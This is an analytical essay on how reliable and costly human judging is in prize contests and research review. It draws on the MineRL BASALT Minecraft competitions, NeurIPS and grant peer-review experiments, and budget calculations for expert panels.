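Ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. KAIROS finished first with an average score of 0.67, followed by obsidian with 0.61, NotYourRL with 0.55 and the fourth team with 0.05. The organisers' baseline agent scored −0.21. It used behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy what people did in similar situations. It had learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one, presumably because pouring water accounts for a tiny fraction of the actions in the recordings.

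The three winning teams used quite different methods. KAIROS wrote a program that switched between subtasks according to what the agent could see, using an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The agent learned navigation from the recordings, but the team scripted many of the other steps. KAIROS won because of its waterfalls, which scored 2.81, and was close to average on everything else. Obsidian's agents learned entirely from the recordings, through an algorithm that infers what the people in them were trying to achieve.

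NotYourRL came closest to the kind of research the organisers had in mind. The team planned to train a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, and to train its agent to do what the model rated highly. It ran out of time to collect people's preferences, so it generated preferences with simple rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to an agent's. The model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but training on its predictions didn't visibly improve the agent. The team dropped the model and submitted an agent that had learned only by imitation.

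The organisers were prepared to provide up to ten hours of live human feedback when they retrained each leading team's agents, but none of the top teams used it. The contest produced several ways to learn from recordings, which count as human feedback under the organisers' broad definition, but little evidence about whether agents can learn from people's reactions to what they do.

The order of the top three may also be due to luck. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, an uncertainty of 0.7 on each task gives an uncertainty of 0.35 on the average, but only 0.12 separated first place from third. The organisers accept that a second round of judging might have ranked the three differently, though they consider the gap between these teams and the rest large. According to Milani and colleagues, about 80% of the 2021 judgements were draws.

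Entrants had little idea of how they were doing during the contest. The organisers could not afford to pay judges throughout, so they set up a public leaderboard on which anyone could compare two agents. The plan required entrants to spend an hour or two judging other teams' agents each time they submitted a new one. A lottery also offered prizes to people who helped. There were still too few judgements, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard. If the organisers had used their fallback plan and judged only the entries at the top of the leaderboard, they might have eliminated the eventual winners.

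Judging also took much longer than the two weeks scheduled, even though there were fewer entries than the organisers expected. They announced the winners only about a week before the December workshop and recommended that future contests allow three months for judging.

### Fewer entries than the diamond contest

MineRL Diamond had around 450 registered participants and 1,190 submissions in 2021. BASALT had around 300 participants and 271 submissions, so its participants submitted about a third as often. Only about five teams did more than modify the organisers' baseline.

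Human judging may not be the whole explanation, because Diamond was an established contest with a familiar goal and BASALT was new. The organisers blamed a confusing submission system that required four agents, and tasks so hard that even finding a cave was difficult. But they also said that, without a reward function, entrants could not easily tell whether a change had improved their agent, and that the public leaderboard was too unreliable to help. A contest judged by humans may therefore need to pay for judging while entrants are still working, as well as at the end.

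In 2022 the number of submissions rose to 504. Milani and colleagues count 446 participants that year, up from 358 in 2021, though the earlier estimate for 2021 was lower. They attribute some of the increase in submissions to an introductory track in which agents had to make a diamond shovel and software awarded the points. The number of teams that scored above the baseline in the final rankings rose only from seven to eight. Milani and colleagues suspect that most of the additional teams were less experienced.

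### Judging in 2022

Eight people made all the comparisons for the first contest. For the second, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Judges needed at least 10,000 completed tasks on the site and an acceptance rate of at least 99%. They also had to pass a short test on Minecraft and explain each choice in writing. The organisers read the explanations and removed 417 answers, about 12% of the total, for faults such as duplicated or irrelevant text. This left 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 judges, who spent 273 hours on them.

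In 2022, judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons on the cave task, 31% on waterfalls and 44% on both pens and houses, down from 80% earlier. The improvement has several possible explanations. The agents were better, since entrants could now build on VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to move around Minecraft from videos of people playing. The organisers point out that the judges were also different people. The comparisons also included two skilled human players and an agent that pressed keys at random, which were presumably easy to tell apart from the other entries. The fall in draws is therefore weak evidence that the new judges were better at distinguishing between similar agents.

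The organisers expected each answer to take 15 minutes and wanted to pay $15 an hour, so they offered $3.75 per answer. Judges needed just over five minutes on average, so they earned about $44 an hour. *BEDD* reports a total cost of $14,849 ($4.87 per valid comparison), almost three-quarters of the $20,000 prize fund. At $15 for each hour worked, the total would have been about $4,100, or $1.34 per comparison.

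The bill comes to about $870 for each of the 17 agents in the comparisons. The 2021 proposal had estimated $100 per submission. The $870 excludes most of the organisers' own time. They built the judging website, wrote the Minecraft test, checked the explanations and ran every agent to produce the videos. They also retrained the finalists' agents, which could take up to four days of computing and ten hours of paid human feedback. The recordings that entrants learned from were a separate expense, with $10,000 set aside to pay contractors $20 an hour to play the game.

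### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose that judges who choose between two agents prefer the better one 55% of the time. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, the organisers would need roughly

n = 1.96²·p(1 − p)/d²

comparisons. With a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 384 at p = 0.5, which is the usual cautious assumption, and 380 at p = 0.55. The result would be a range from 50% to 60%, which is only just enough to show that one agent is better than the other.

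Draws don't count towards the 384. If 44% of answers are draws, as on the pen task, the organisers need about 690 comparisons to judge one pair of agents on one task, which would cost about $3,300 at the 2022 rate. If 80% are draws, they need about 1,900, which would cost over $9,000.

The 2022 contest had 17 agents, which make 136 possible pairs. The 3,049 comparisons over four tasks average between five and six for each pair on each task. TrueSkill can rank the agents from so few because it combines results across pairs. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it rates A above C even if no judge has compared the two directly. Each agent took part in about 90 comparisons on each task, and all of them contributed to its score. The organisers also chose the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most. This method assumes that all the agents lie on a single scale from worse to better.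 That assumption would be misleading if, for example, some judges cared mainly about a waterfall's location and others about the photograph.

More judging would not have removed the error that came from testing the agents in only about ten worlds per task. Hundreds of comparisons between two agents would show the same videos dozens of times. They would measure the judges' opinion of those videos more precisely, but an agent that happened to start near a cave in several of them would still look better than it was.

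### The scripted winner of 2022

GoUp, a team from the Chinese games company NetEase, won the second contest with an average of 0.73. UniTeam came second with 0.13 and voggite third with 0.06. The baseline, now an adapted version of VPT, scored −0.32, and the random agent scored −1.35. The two human players, both members of the organising team, scored 2.17 and 2.43. Since the scores depend on which agents are in the pool, GoUp's 0.73 is not evidence that it was better than the previous year's winner.

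AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* announced an additional $100,000 for any agent that reached human level on three of the four tasks. No agent came close to meeting this standard, which required judges to prefer its videos to those of human players at least half the time.

GoUp wrote down how a person would do each task and turned this into code. Its agent used VPT to walk around, and image-recognition models, trained on thousands of pictures the team had labelled, to spot caves, animals and flat ground. The agent then followed a script. To build a house, it carried out fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door. This worked much better than anything the other teams tried, and GoUp led on every task except the cave task.

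UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the moment most similar to its own situation and copied what the person did next, until the two situations differed too much. Voggite improved the baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying a bucket.

The judges had no reason to mark GoUp down, because they saw only the videos and the rules allowed scripts. However, a script for building Minecraft houses doesn't help anyone who wants an AI system to learn what people mean. The judges measured how well agents did the tasks, but the organisers cared about how the agents had learned to do them. The organisers of MineRL Diamond had dealt with a similar problem by restricting the methods entrants could use, which meant constantly explaining which methods were allowed and checking that entrants had followed the rules.

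BASALT's organisers instead offered separate research prizes. Each of their five advisers read descriptions of the methods, watched videos of the agents and independently chose one team to receive $1,000. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt, and one chose KAIROS, which had entered again. KABasalt and KAIROS had both used people's preferences between videos, as the organisers had hoped. Both finished slightly below the baseline, scoring −0.38 and −0.36.

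The advisers generally preferred elegant and ambitious ideas, even when the agents performed poorly. This seems right for a research contest, but three of the five prizes therefore depended on the advisers' expectations of what an idea might lead to, which the main ranking could not confirm. The research prizes also totaled only $5,000, compared with $14,000 for the top three places, so a team that wanted money still had good reason to write scripts.

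### The dataset and its later use

The organisers released the judgements and recordings as BEDD. It contains 361 hours of recordings of people doing the four tasks and all 3,049 comparisons, along with the judges' written reasons and their answers to more specific questions. Researchers with a new agent can pay judges to compare it with the 17 existing ones, whose videos are in the dataset, without repeating the whole contest. They can also use the comparisons to train a program to imitate the judges. The organisers suggested using such a program for quick tests during development but insisted that people should do the final evaluation.

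The specific questions reveal details that a simple record of success or failure would miss. GoUp's agent made waterfalls about as often as the human players did, but the judges thought its locations and photographs were much worse. On the cave task, it was reasonably good at going where caves were likely, but it seemed to have more trouble recognising a cave when one came into view.

Several teams continued their work afterwards. UniTeam published its method in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023). A thesis, *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), used the competition's tasks to study why agents based on VPT lose track of long tasks, and traced the problem to how little of the recent past the agents can see.

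The most informative later use of the BASALT tasks is in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its agent, Mirror, has two parts. A large video model, trained on recordings of people playing and then on recordings for each task, generates a short video of what a competent player would do next. A second model chooses the key presses and mouse movements to reproduce that video. It learns by trying to follow the videos, without a reward function or any record of which keys people pressed. After five hours of game time, Mirror found a cave in 82% of attempts and made a waterfall in 36%. A version that learned from recorded key presses reached 91% and 45%. Neither version ever completed a pen or a house.

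Instead of using human judges, Ryu and colleagues counted a cave as found if the agent entered it. They counted a waterfall as made, whether or not it was beautiful, if the agent poured the water and ended the game facing the result. They also tested several of the 2022 entries this way, so the judges' scores can be compared with a simple success rate.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
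|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | 0.31 (36%) | 1.21 (36%) | 0.28 (18%) | 1.11 (91%) |
| UniTeam | 0.56 (64%) | −0.10 (0%) | 0.02 (0%) | 0.04 (0%) |
| KAIROS | −0.35 (27%) | −0.32 (0%) | −0.41 (0%) | −0.36 (0%) |
| Human players | 1.94, 2.52 (95%) | 1.94, 2.42 (100%) | 2.52, 2.46 (95%) | 2.28, 2.34 (100%) |

*Judges' scores from 2022, with success rates from Ryu and colleagues in brackets.*

There were only 11 test worlds, so each success adds 9 percentage points to an entry's success rate. On waterfalls, GoUp and the version of Mirror trained on recorded key presses differ by just one success. Even so, wherever two entries' success rates differ, the judges had ranked them in the same order. UniTeam came second in the contest, although it failed three of the four tasks every time in the later test. Many of the 2022 comparisons must have been between two failures, which would help to explain the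 draws. A crude automatic check could probably have identified the winner at much lower cost.

On the house task, by contrast, GoUp succeeded in 91% of attempts, almost as often as people did, but the judges gave it less than half the score of either human player. Once an agent can reliably build something that counts as a house, people are needed to judge whether it is a good one. Most BASALT entries never reached that stage, so the contests tested human judging mainly where it was least needed.

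Research on Minecraft agents has since relied mostly on goals that software can check. *OpenHA* (2025) reports success rates on more than 800 tasks, and *Mine Odyssey* (2026) uses an agent's position in the game to check that it has visited a list of places in order. The version of Mirror trained on recorded key presses finds a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long attempts, compared with 0.7% for the previous best agent trained on the same kind of data.

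Agents built on general-purpose language models have progressed much further in the game. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes four agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters through a software library. BASALT allows agents to use only the image on the screen, so the victory doesn't show whether the same models could build a house that judges would like under those rules.

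## How often judges disagree

Many of the agents that BASALT's judges compared had failed outright, but judges of research usually choose among competent pieces of work. In experiments on conference papers and grant proposals, they often disagree with each other.

Judges disagree for at least three reasons. They may be careless and skim an entry or miss an error in a proof. The criteria may be vague, so that careful judges answer different questions, as the annotators in the Arabic fact-checking task did. Judges may also understand the entry and the criteria but value different things. For example, one may prefer a bold idea that could fail, and another a modest result that is certainly true.

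Adding judges can reduce errors from carelessness, because different people's slips are independent and tend to cancel out in the average. When criteria are vague or values conflict, a larger panel gives a more stable result, which a second panel from the same pool would probably also reach, but that result could still be wrong. If 60% of the available judges prefer bold ideas, a large panel will reliably favour bold ideas, and a panel from a different pool might reliably do the opposite. Adding judges also can't correct a mistake that they all make.

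### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that hosted BASALT, has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. Each time, the organisers gave about 10% of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were accepted by both.

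The second experiment, in 2021, was five times as large. The committees did not know about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed about 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed about 35.1%. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted. Reviewing was about as consistent as in 2014, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

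A prize contest has to pick out the best few entries, and the committees agreed much less about those. One committee chose 29 papers and the other 25 for the talks and "spotlights" that the conference reserves for its most notable work. Only three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one. The committees also considered how many people a paper might interest, which may be more subjective than its quality, but the judges of many prizes do the same.

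Agreement within a panel is weaker evidence than it seems. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. The experiment may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who had given them higher scores.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the senior reviewers in charge of the 203 disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper was borderline and the committees had no real disagreement. In another 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Some disputes were about how valuable a contribution was. In others, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Organisers can settle the second kind of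 dispute without recruiting anyone else, by showing each judge what the others have found.

Even a consistent committee could be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers, those with higher scores received more citations. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and any correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores are all fairly high. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

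### Reliability and the number of judges

Reliability is the share of the variation in judges' scores that reflects real differences between entries. If the entries' quality has variance σ² and a judge's errors have variance τ², one judge's reliability is

r = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

This is also the expected correlation between two independent judges' scores. "Real" has a limited meaning here, because the formula counts as quality anything that judges from the same pool tend to agree on.

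Averaging the scores of k judges whose errors are independent cuts the error variance to τ²/k. The reliability of the average is then σ²/(σ² + τ²/k), which can be rewritten as

r_k = kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how reliable the average score of several judges is. If one judge has a reliability of 0.3, three judges reach 0.56, nine reach 0.79 and ten reach 0.81. An organiser who wants a reliability of 0.8 therefore needs about ten judges for every entry.

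A starting reliability of 0.3 is realistic for research. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) calculates that this implies a reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if each had three. For journal manuscripts, *The present and future of peer review* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies in which the average correlation between two reviewers was 0.34.

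Cortes and Lawrence have a higher estimate for 2014. They split the variance of reviewers' scores into 1.28 shared by reviewers of the same paper, 0.24 for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and 1.27 for individual opinion. If harshness and leniency are excluded, the shared part is 1.28/2.55, or 50%, of the variance. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' averages. But 50% is the reliability of one reviewer, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the averages of three such reviewers should correlate at 0.75. The observed 0.55 implies a reliability of only 0.29 per reviewer. A likely explanation is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's comments and adjusted their scores, so their scores agreed more than those of independent judges would.

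Huang faced the same problem when estimating how consistent ICLR, another machine-learning conference, was from 2017 to 2025. No one had given ICLR papers to two committees, so Huang fitted a statistical model to about 135,000 public reviews and used it to simulate a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers, depending on the year, with no clear trend. The true figure may be higher. When Huang tested the model against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers, but the actual figure was 26.6%.

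### Grant proposals

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) simulated grant reviewing at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 real applications and found no agreement about which were better, in either the scores or the written comments. According to a university press release, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but different reviewers did it differently. This looks more like the result of vague criteria than carelessness.

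All 25 applications had eventually won funding, though, some of them after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, explain why this matters. Reliability depends on how large the differences between entries are relative to the judges' errors, so it falls when the entries are about equally good, even if the judges are just as careful. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. When they kept only the better two-thirds, the estimate for one reviewer fell to zero. They chose these applications using the same noisy scores, which exaggerates the drop. But contest judges face a similar situation once they have a shortlist, so a panel that can easily separate good entries from bad ones may still be unable to choose reliably among the finalists.

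Other studies of grants fit this pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Outstanding work may be an exception. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants and a later reanalysis, in which review scores helped to predict a project's success within the top 2% of scores but were almost no help between 2% and 20%. Another possible explanation is that reviewers give the best scores to famous scientists, whose work is widely cited anyway.

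Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used an experiment with far more reviews of each proposal: 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 people reading each one. Forscher and colleagues estimate that three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take twelve to reach 0.5. All 48 proposals had eventually won funding, so reliability would probably be higher for an ordinary mix of proposals.

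The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers nearly 135,000 reviews of both good and bad applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, but they had about four.

The funder with the lowest reliability in that study also had the smallest disagreements, because its reviewers gave nearly everything similar scores. The same thing may explain an apparent counterexample, the very high agreement that *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports among the reviewers of a European research programme. The paper suggests that they agreed partly because the proposals were so good. If every proposal gets a high score, reviewers will rarely disagree by much, but their scores won't help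 much in choosing between proposals.

### What noise does to the choice of winner

Judges' errors reduce the benefit of attracting many entries. Suppose, as before, that quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so that the best of n entries is expected to be m(n)·σ above average. The judges see only scores, which have a larger standard deviation of σ/√r because they include errors. The highest score is therefore expected to be m(n)·σ/√r above average. Part of that lead is luck. An entry that scores s points above average is expected to be only r·s above average in quality. Multiplying the two gives

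expected quality of the winner = average + √r·m(n)·σ.

With one judge per entry and r = 0.3, the winner of a contest with 200 entries is expected to be 0.55 × 2.75 = 1.50 standard deviations above average. With perfect judges, the expected winner of a contest with only ten entries would be 1.54 standard deviations above average, so judging errors cancel the benefit of the other 190 entries.

| Judges per entry | Reliability | 10 entries | 40 entries | 200 entries |
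|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.18 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Perfect judging | 1.00 | 1.54 | 2.16 | 2.75 |

*Expected quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the average entry.*

A competition with 40 entries and three judges per entry needs 120 reviews, and it is expected to produce a better winner than one with 200 entries and one judge per entry, which needs 200 reviews. An organiser who has trouble finding qualified judges may therefore do better to limit the number of entries.

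The calculation assumes that quality and errors both follow bell curves, that errors are independent of quality and of each other, that all judges are equally reliable and that the highest average score wins. The reliability figure must also come from entries as varied as those in the contest. The assumptions that errors are independent and that quality follows a bell curve are especially doubtful. If judges share a weakness for polished writing, adding judges will help less than the table suggests. But quality may have a much longer upper tail than a bell curve, and even unreliable judges will probably notice an entry as far ahead as the winner of the Vesuvius Challenge was.

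### When different judges produce a different ranking

At WMT, the machine-translation competition, the ranking depended on who did the judging, although the formulas treat judges as interchangeable. In 2020, WMT used crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, to rank systems. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators reassess the top systems in two language pairs. The professionals marked specific errors and could see the whole document. Their ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers', and they clearly preferred human translations to machine translations. Some automatic measures also did better than the crowd workers.

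More crowd workers would have made the crowd's ranking more stable, but would not have fixed this. The professionals also used a different method, so their expertise may not account for the whole difference. But there were already reasons to doubt crowd workers. In 2018, researchers had found no significant difference between the ratings of a machine's translations and a professional's. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw sentences out of context. Studies that supported the use of crowd workers had tested older, worse systems, whose mistakes were presumably easier to spot. Judges who are good enough for a contest's early entries may therefore not be good enough for later, better ones.

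Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other people do, so in a contest like WMT, which still relies on people for its final ranking, choosing those people well matters more than whether they agree. Hesselberg and colleagues found that specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, although they had predicted that specialists would agree more. Seniority seems to make little difference to agreement. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports that when reviewers ranked proposals for using the ALMA telescope, how often two of them put a pair of proposals in the same order varied by less than 1% with career stage.

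### Can organisers make judges more reliable?

Few contests can find ten experts for every entry, so organisers would like each judgement to be more reliable. The evidence that training helps is weak. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of training for reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method worked. This may be because most of the disagreement in their own data arose from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications, which general training is unlikely to change. Lasting differences between reviewers, such as a habit of scoring harshly, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in how far scores were from the average for the same application. Completely removing every reviewer's harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%.

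Rubrics have not yet solved the problem of vague criteria, though they should help. Forscher and colleagues' reviewers used the NIH's official rubric, which has separate scores for qualities such as significance and innovation, but it would still take about 20 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on significance. Reviewers may agree more easily in physics, because they can often follow the whole argument of a theoretical paper. Even there, *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* reports correlations between two reviewers of only 0.36 for originality, 0.39 for significance and 0.40 for rigour.

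NIH reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were simply counting past grants and publications, which is easy to do consistently but may not be a good guide to the quality of the proposal. A rubric can also raise agreement by steering judges towards whatever is easy to count. Organisers should therefore be wary of a rubric whose only known merit is that judges agree when they use it.

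Written justifications don't seem to make judges agree more. Forscher and colleagues counted certain types of words in reviews, such as praise or criticism, and found almost no agreement between the counts for reviewers of the same proposal. They estimate that reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take at least 86 reviewers. Counting words is a crude test, since two people can make the same objection in different language. Justifications are more useful for catching careless judges, which is how BASALT's organisers used them. They also let other judges check a specific claim, such as that a proof has a gap.

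Pairwise comparison removes the effect of harshness, since a harsh judge is equally harsh on both entries. But harshness explains only a little of the disagreement. In Cortes and Lawrence's figures for 2014, removing it raises the reliability of one reviewer from 0.46 to 0.50. Judges still often disagree when they compare research ideas directly. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers cast more than 6,000 votes comparing pairs of ideas written by language models. When at least two of them judged the same pair, they agreed about its overall quality 56.8% of the time. This is no better than ordinary scoring, since two judges with a reliability of 0.3 would be expected to agree about 60% of the time on two randomly chosen entries. *Ideation Arena* also reports an agreement of about 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is hard to reconcile with 56.8%, because chance alone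 would give about 50% unless ties were common.

Discussion can create an appearance of agreement. For *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues assigned 42 experienced NIH reviewers to four panels and gave the panels overlapping sets of applications from a pool of 25. On the same scale, average agreement within a panel rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 afterwards, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Only 12 applications came up for discussion in more than one panel, so the fall is uncertain, but discussion clearly didn't lead the panels to agree with each other.

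In one of the recorded meetings, all three reviewers of an application had announced a 4 on the NIH's scale of 1 (best) to 9 (worst) when the chair remarked that this was a very good score given the concerns they had raised. One reviewer changed to 5 and the other two immediately followed. Another panel, with a different chair, might well have kept the 4. Organisers can limit this influence by collecting independent scores first and using the discussion to check facts, such as whether an error is real, rather than to negotiate the scores.

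The last remedy is to accept that some entries can't be ranked and to give them equal prizes. Suppose three judges, each with a reliability of 0.3, score each of 40 entries. The gap between the two highest averages will typically be about 0.4 standard deviations of the scores. Under the same assumptions as before, the leader has only about a 63% chance of being better than the runner-up. For a 90% chance, the gap would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations, which would be very unusual. If a contest pays $50,000 for first place and $10,000 for second, luck therefore often decides who gets most of the $40,000 difference.

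Some funders choose by lottery when proposals are too close to call. The press release on the NIH simulation suggests rejecting the weak proposals and drawing lots among the rest, and *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation as funders that have tried partly random selection. A grant programme needs a lottery because it can't fund every good proposal, but a contest can divide the money, as the Vesuvius Challenge did among its three runners-up. Equal prizes don't help anyone find the best entry, but they let judges avoid announcing a ranking that another panel would probably reverse, and they give later researchers a reason to read several good entries instead of one.

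## What judging costs

A reliable ranking may take ten judges per entry, and whether a sponsor can afford them depends mostly on who is qualified to judge. BASALT paid $4.87 per comparison because anyone who knew Minecraft could say which of two waterfalls was better. Judges of an argument about how to train an honest AI model need to have worked on such problems. Few people have, and they need hours to read an entry properly, time they could otherwise spend on their own research.

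### The budget for an expert panel

Suppose an expert's time costs $150 an hour and reading an entry takes two hours, so each reading costs $300. If three experts read each of 200 entries, they spend 1,200 hours and the sponsor pays $180,000. Ten experts per entry would cost $600,000 and take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

A cheaper plan is to have one expert screen each entry for 20 minutes, which costs $10,000, and send the best 30 to ten experts, which costs another $90,000. How much this gives up depends on the reliability of a quick reading. Suppose it is 0.2, compared with 0.3 for a full one. The top 30 of 200 entries have screening scores that average 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, so their quality is expected to average √0.2 × 1.55 = 0.69 above it. Their quality still varies, with a standard deviation of 0.92. The ten experts' combined reliability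 falls slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78, because the shortlisted entries are more alike. The best of 30 draws is expected to be 2.04 standard deviations above average, so the expected quality of the winner is

0.69 + √0.78 × 2.04 × 0.92 = 2.35.

| Plan | Expert hours | Cost | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 entries, three experts each | 1,200 | $180,000 | 2.06 |
| 200 entries, ten experts each | 4,000 | $600,000 | 2.47 |
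| 40 entries, ten experts each | 800 | $120,000 | 1.95 |
| 200 entries screened, 30 read by ten experts | 667 | $100,000 | 2.35 |

*Quality is in standard deviations above the average entry.*

Screening is the cheapest of these plans, does nearly as well as the most expensive, and beats limiting the contest to 40 entries. Even if the quick reading had a reliability of 0.1, the expected winner would be 2.24 standard deviations above average, still better than if three experts had read every entry.

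However, with a reliability of 0.2, the best entry has about a 42% chance of missing the shortlist. The expected loss is small only because another entry nearly as good usually makes it. If only one of the 200 entries solves the problem, a quick reader might reject the only one the sponsor wanted. A second independent screener costs another $10,000 and reduces the chance of losing the best entry to about 26%.

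These figures also depend on the screener's errors being random. But a hurried reader is probably more likely to misjudge an entry that uses unfamiliar terms or methods, and such entries often come from the outsiders an open contest is meant to attract. Organisers could partly protect these entrants by advancing any entry that either screener wants to keep, instead of averaging the two scores.

Published figures for the cost of expert judging are scarce, largely because experts seldom charge for it. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that nearly all academic reviewers work without pay, and many are students or junior researchers. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. It sent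 22,977 of them for full review. Paying for three readings of each paper at the rates above would have cost about $20.7 million. A prize contest can't count on this much free labour, since conference reviewers often submit papers themselves and need others to review them.

### When entries are cheap to write

AI has made it much cheaper to write an entry, but an expert still needs as long to read one. Someone who cares only about the money will enter whenever

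p·V > c,

where p is the chance of winning, V is the prize and c is the cost of entering. If the prize is $50,000 and an AI-written essay costs $5 to produce, a chance of just over one in 10,000 is enough.

The effect is visible at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers that journals have not yet reviewed. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore roughly doubled in eight years, then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Machine-learning conferences have grown even faster. In a social-media post, Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR's 2027 conference at 60,000 and included a colleague's statement that this is more than in all previous years combined.

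Bug bounties are closer to prize contests. A software project offers money for reports of security flaws, and someone has to check whether each flaw is real. Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products in October 2026. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes the decision to a sharp rise in automated reports, many of them invalid. If it takes an expert 20 minutes to reject a report and only one in twenty is real, the project spends about $1,000 of expert time for each real flaw, not counting the time to fix it.

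The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, tried several remedies before they ended their bounty in January 2026. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports that the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little. An effective ban on AI would also have excluded useful reports. According to an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. Organisers therefore have good reason to screen entries by quality and ignore how people wrote them.

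Submissions have not risen as sharply in every field. In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) estimates that between 25 and 50% of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing by summer 2026. The number of working papers has grown substantially, but his figures show a less dramatic change in submissions to conferences and journals. Researchers may be using AI mainly to write papers they would have written anyway. A cash prize open to everyone is probably at greater risk of a flood of entries, since it also attracts people with no reputation in the field to protect.

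### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, judging can be much cheaper when experts don't have to read everything. In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model had solved or made progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of computing on ChatGPT's Pro service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate that this much computing costs between $100 and $1,000. Three two-hour readings of each manuscript, at $150 an hour, would cost about $650,000, and many manuscripts would need far more than two hours, including a 199-page one about the zeta function that describes how prime numbers are spaced.

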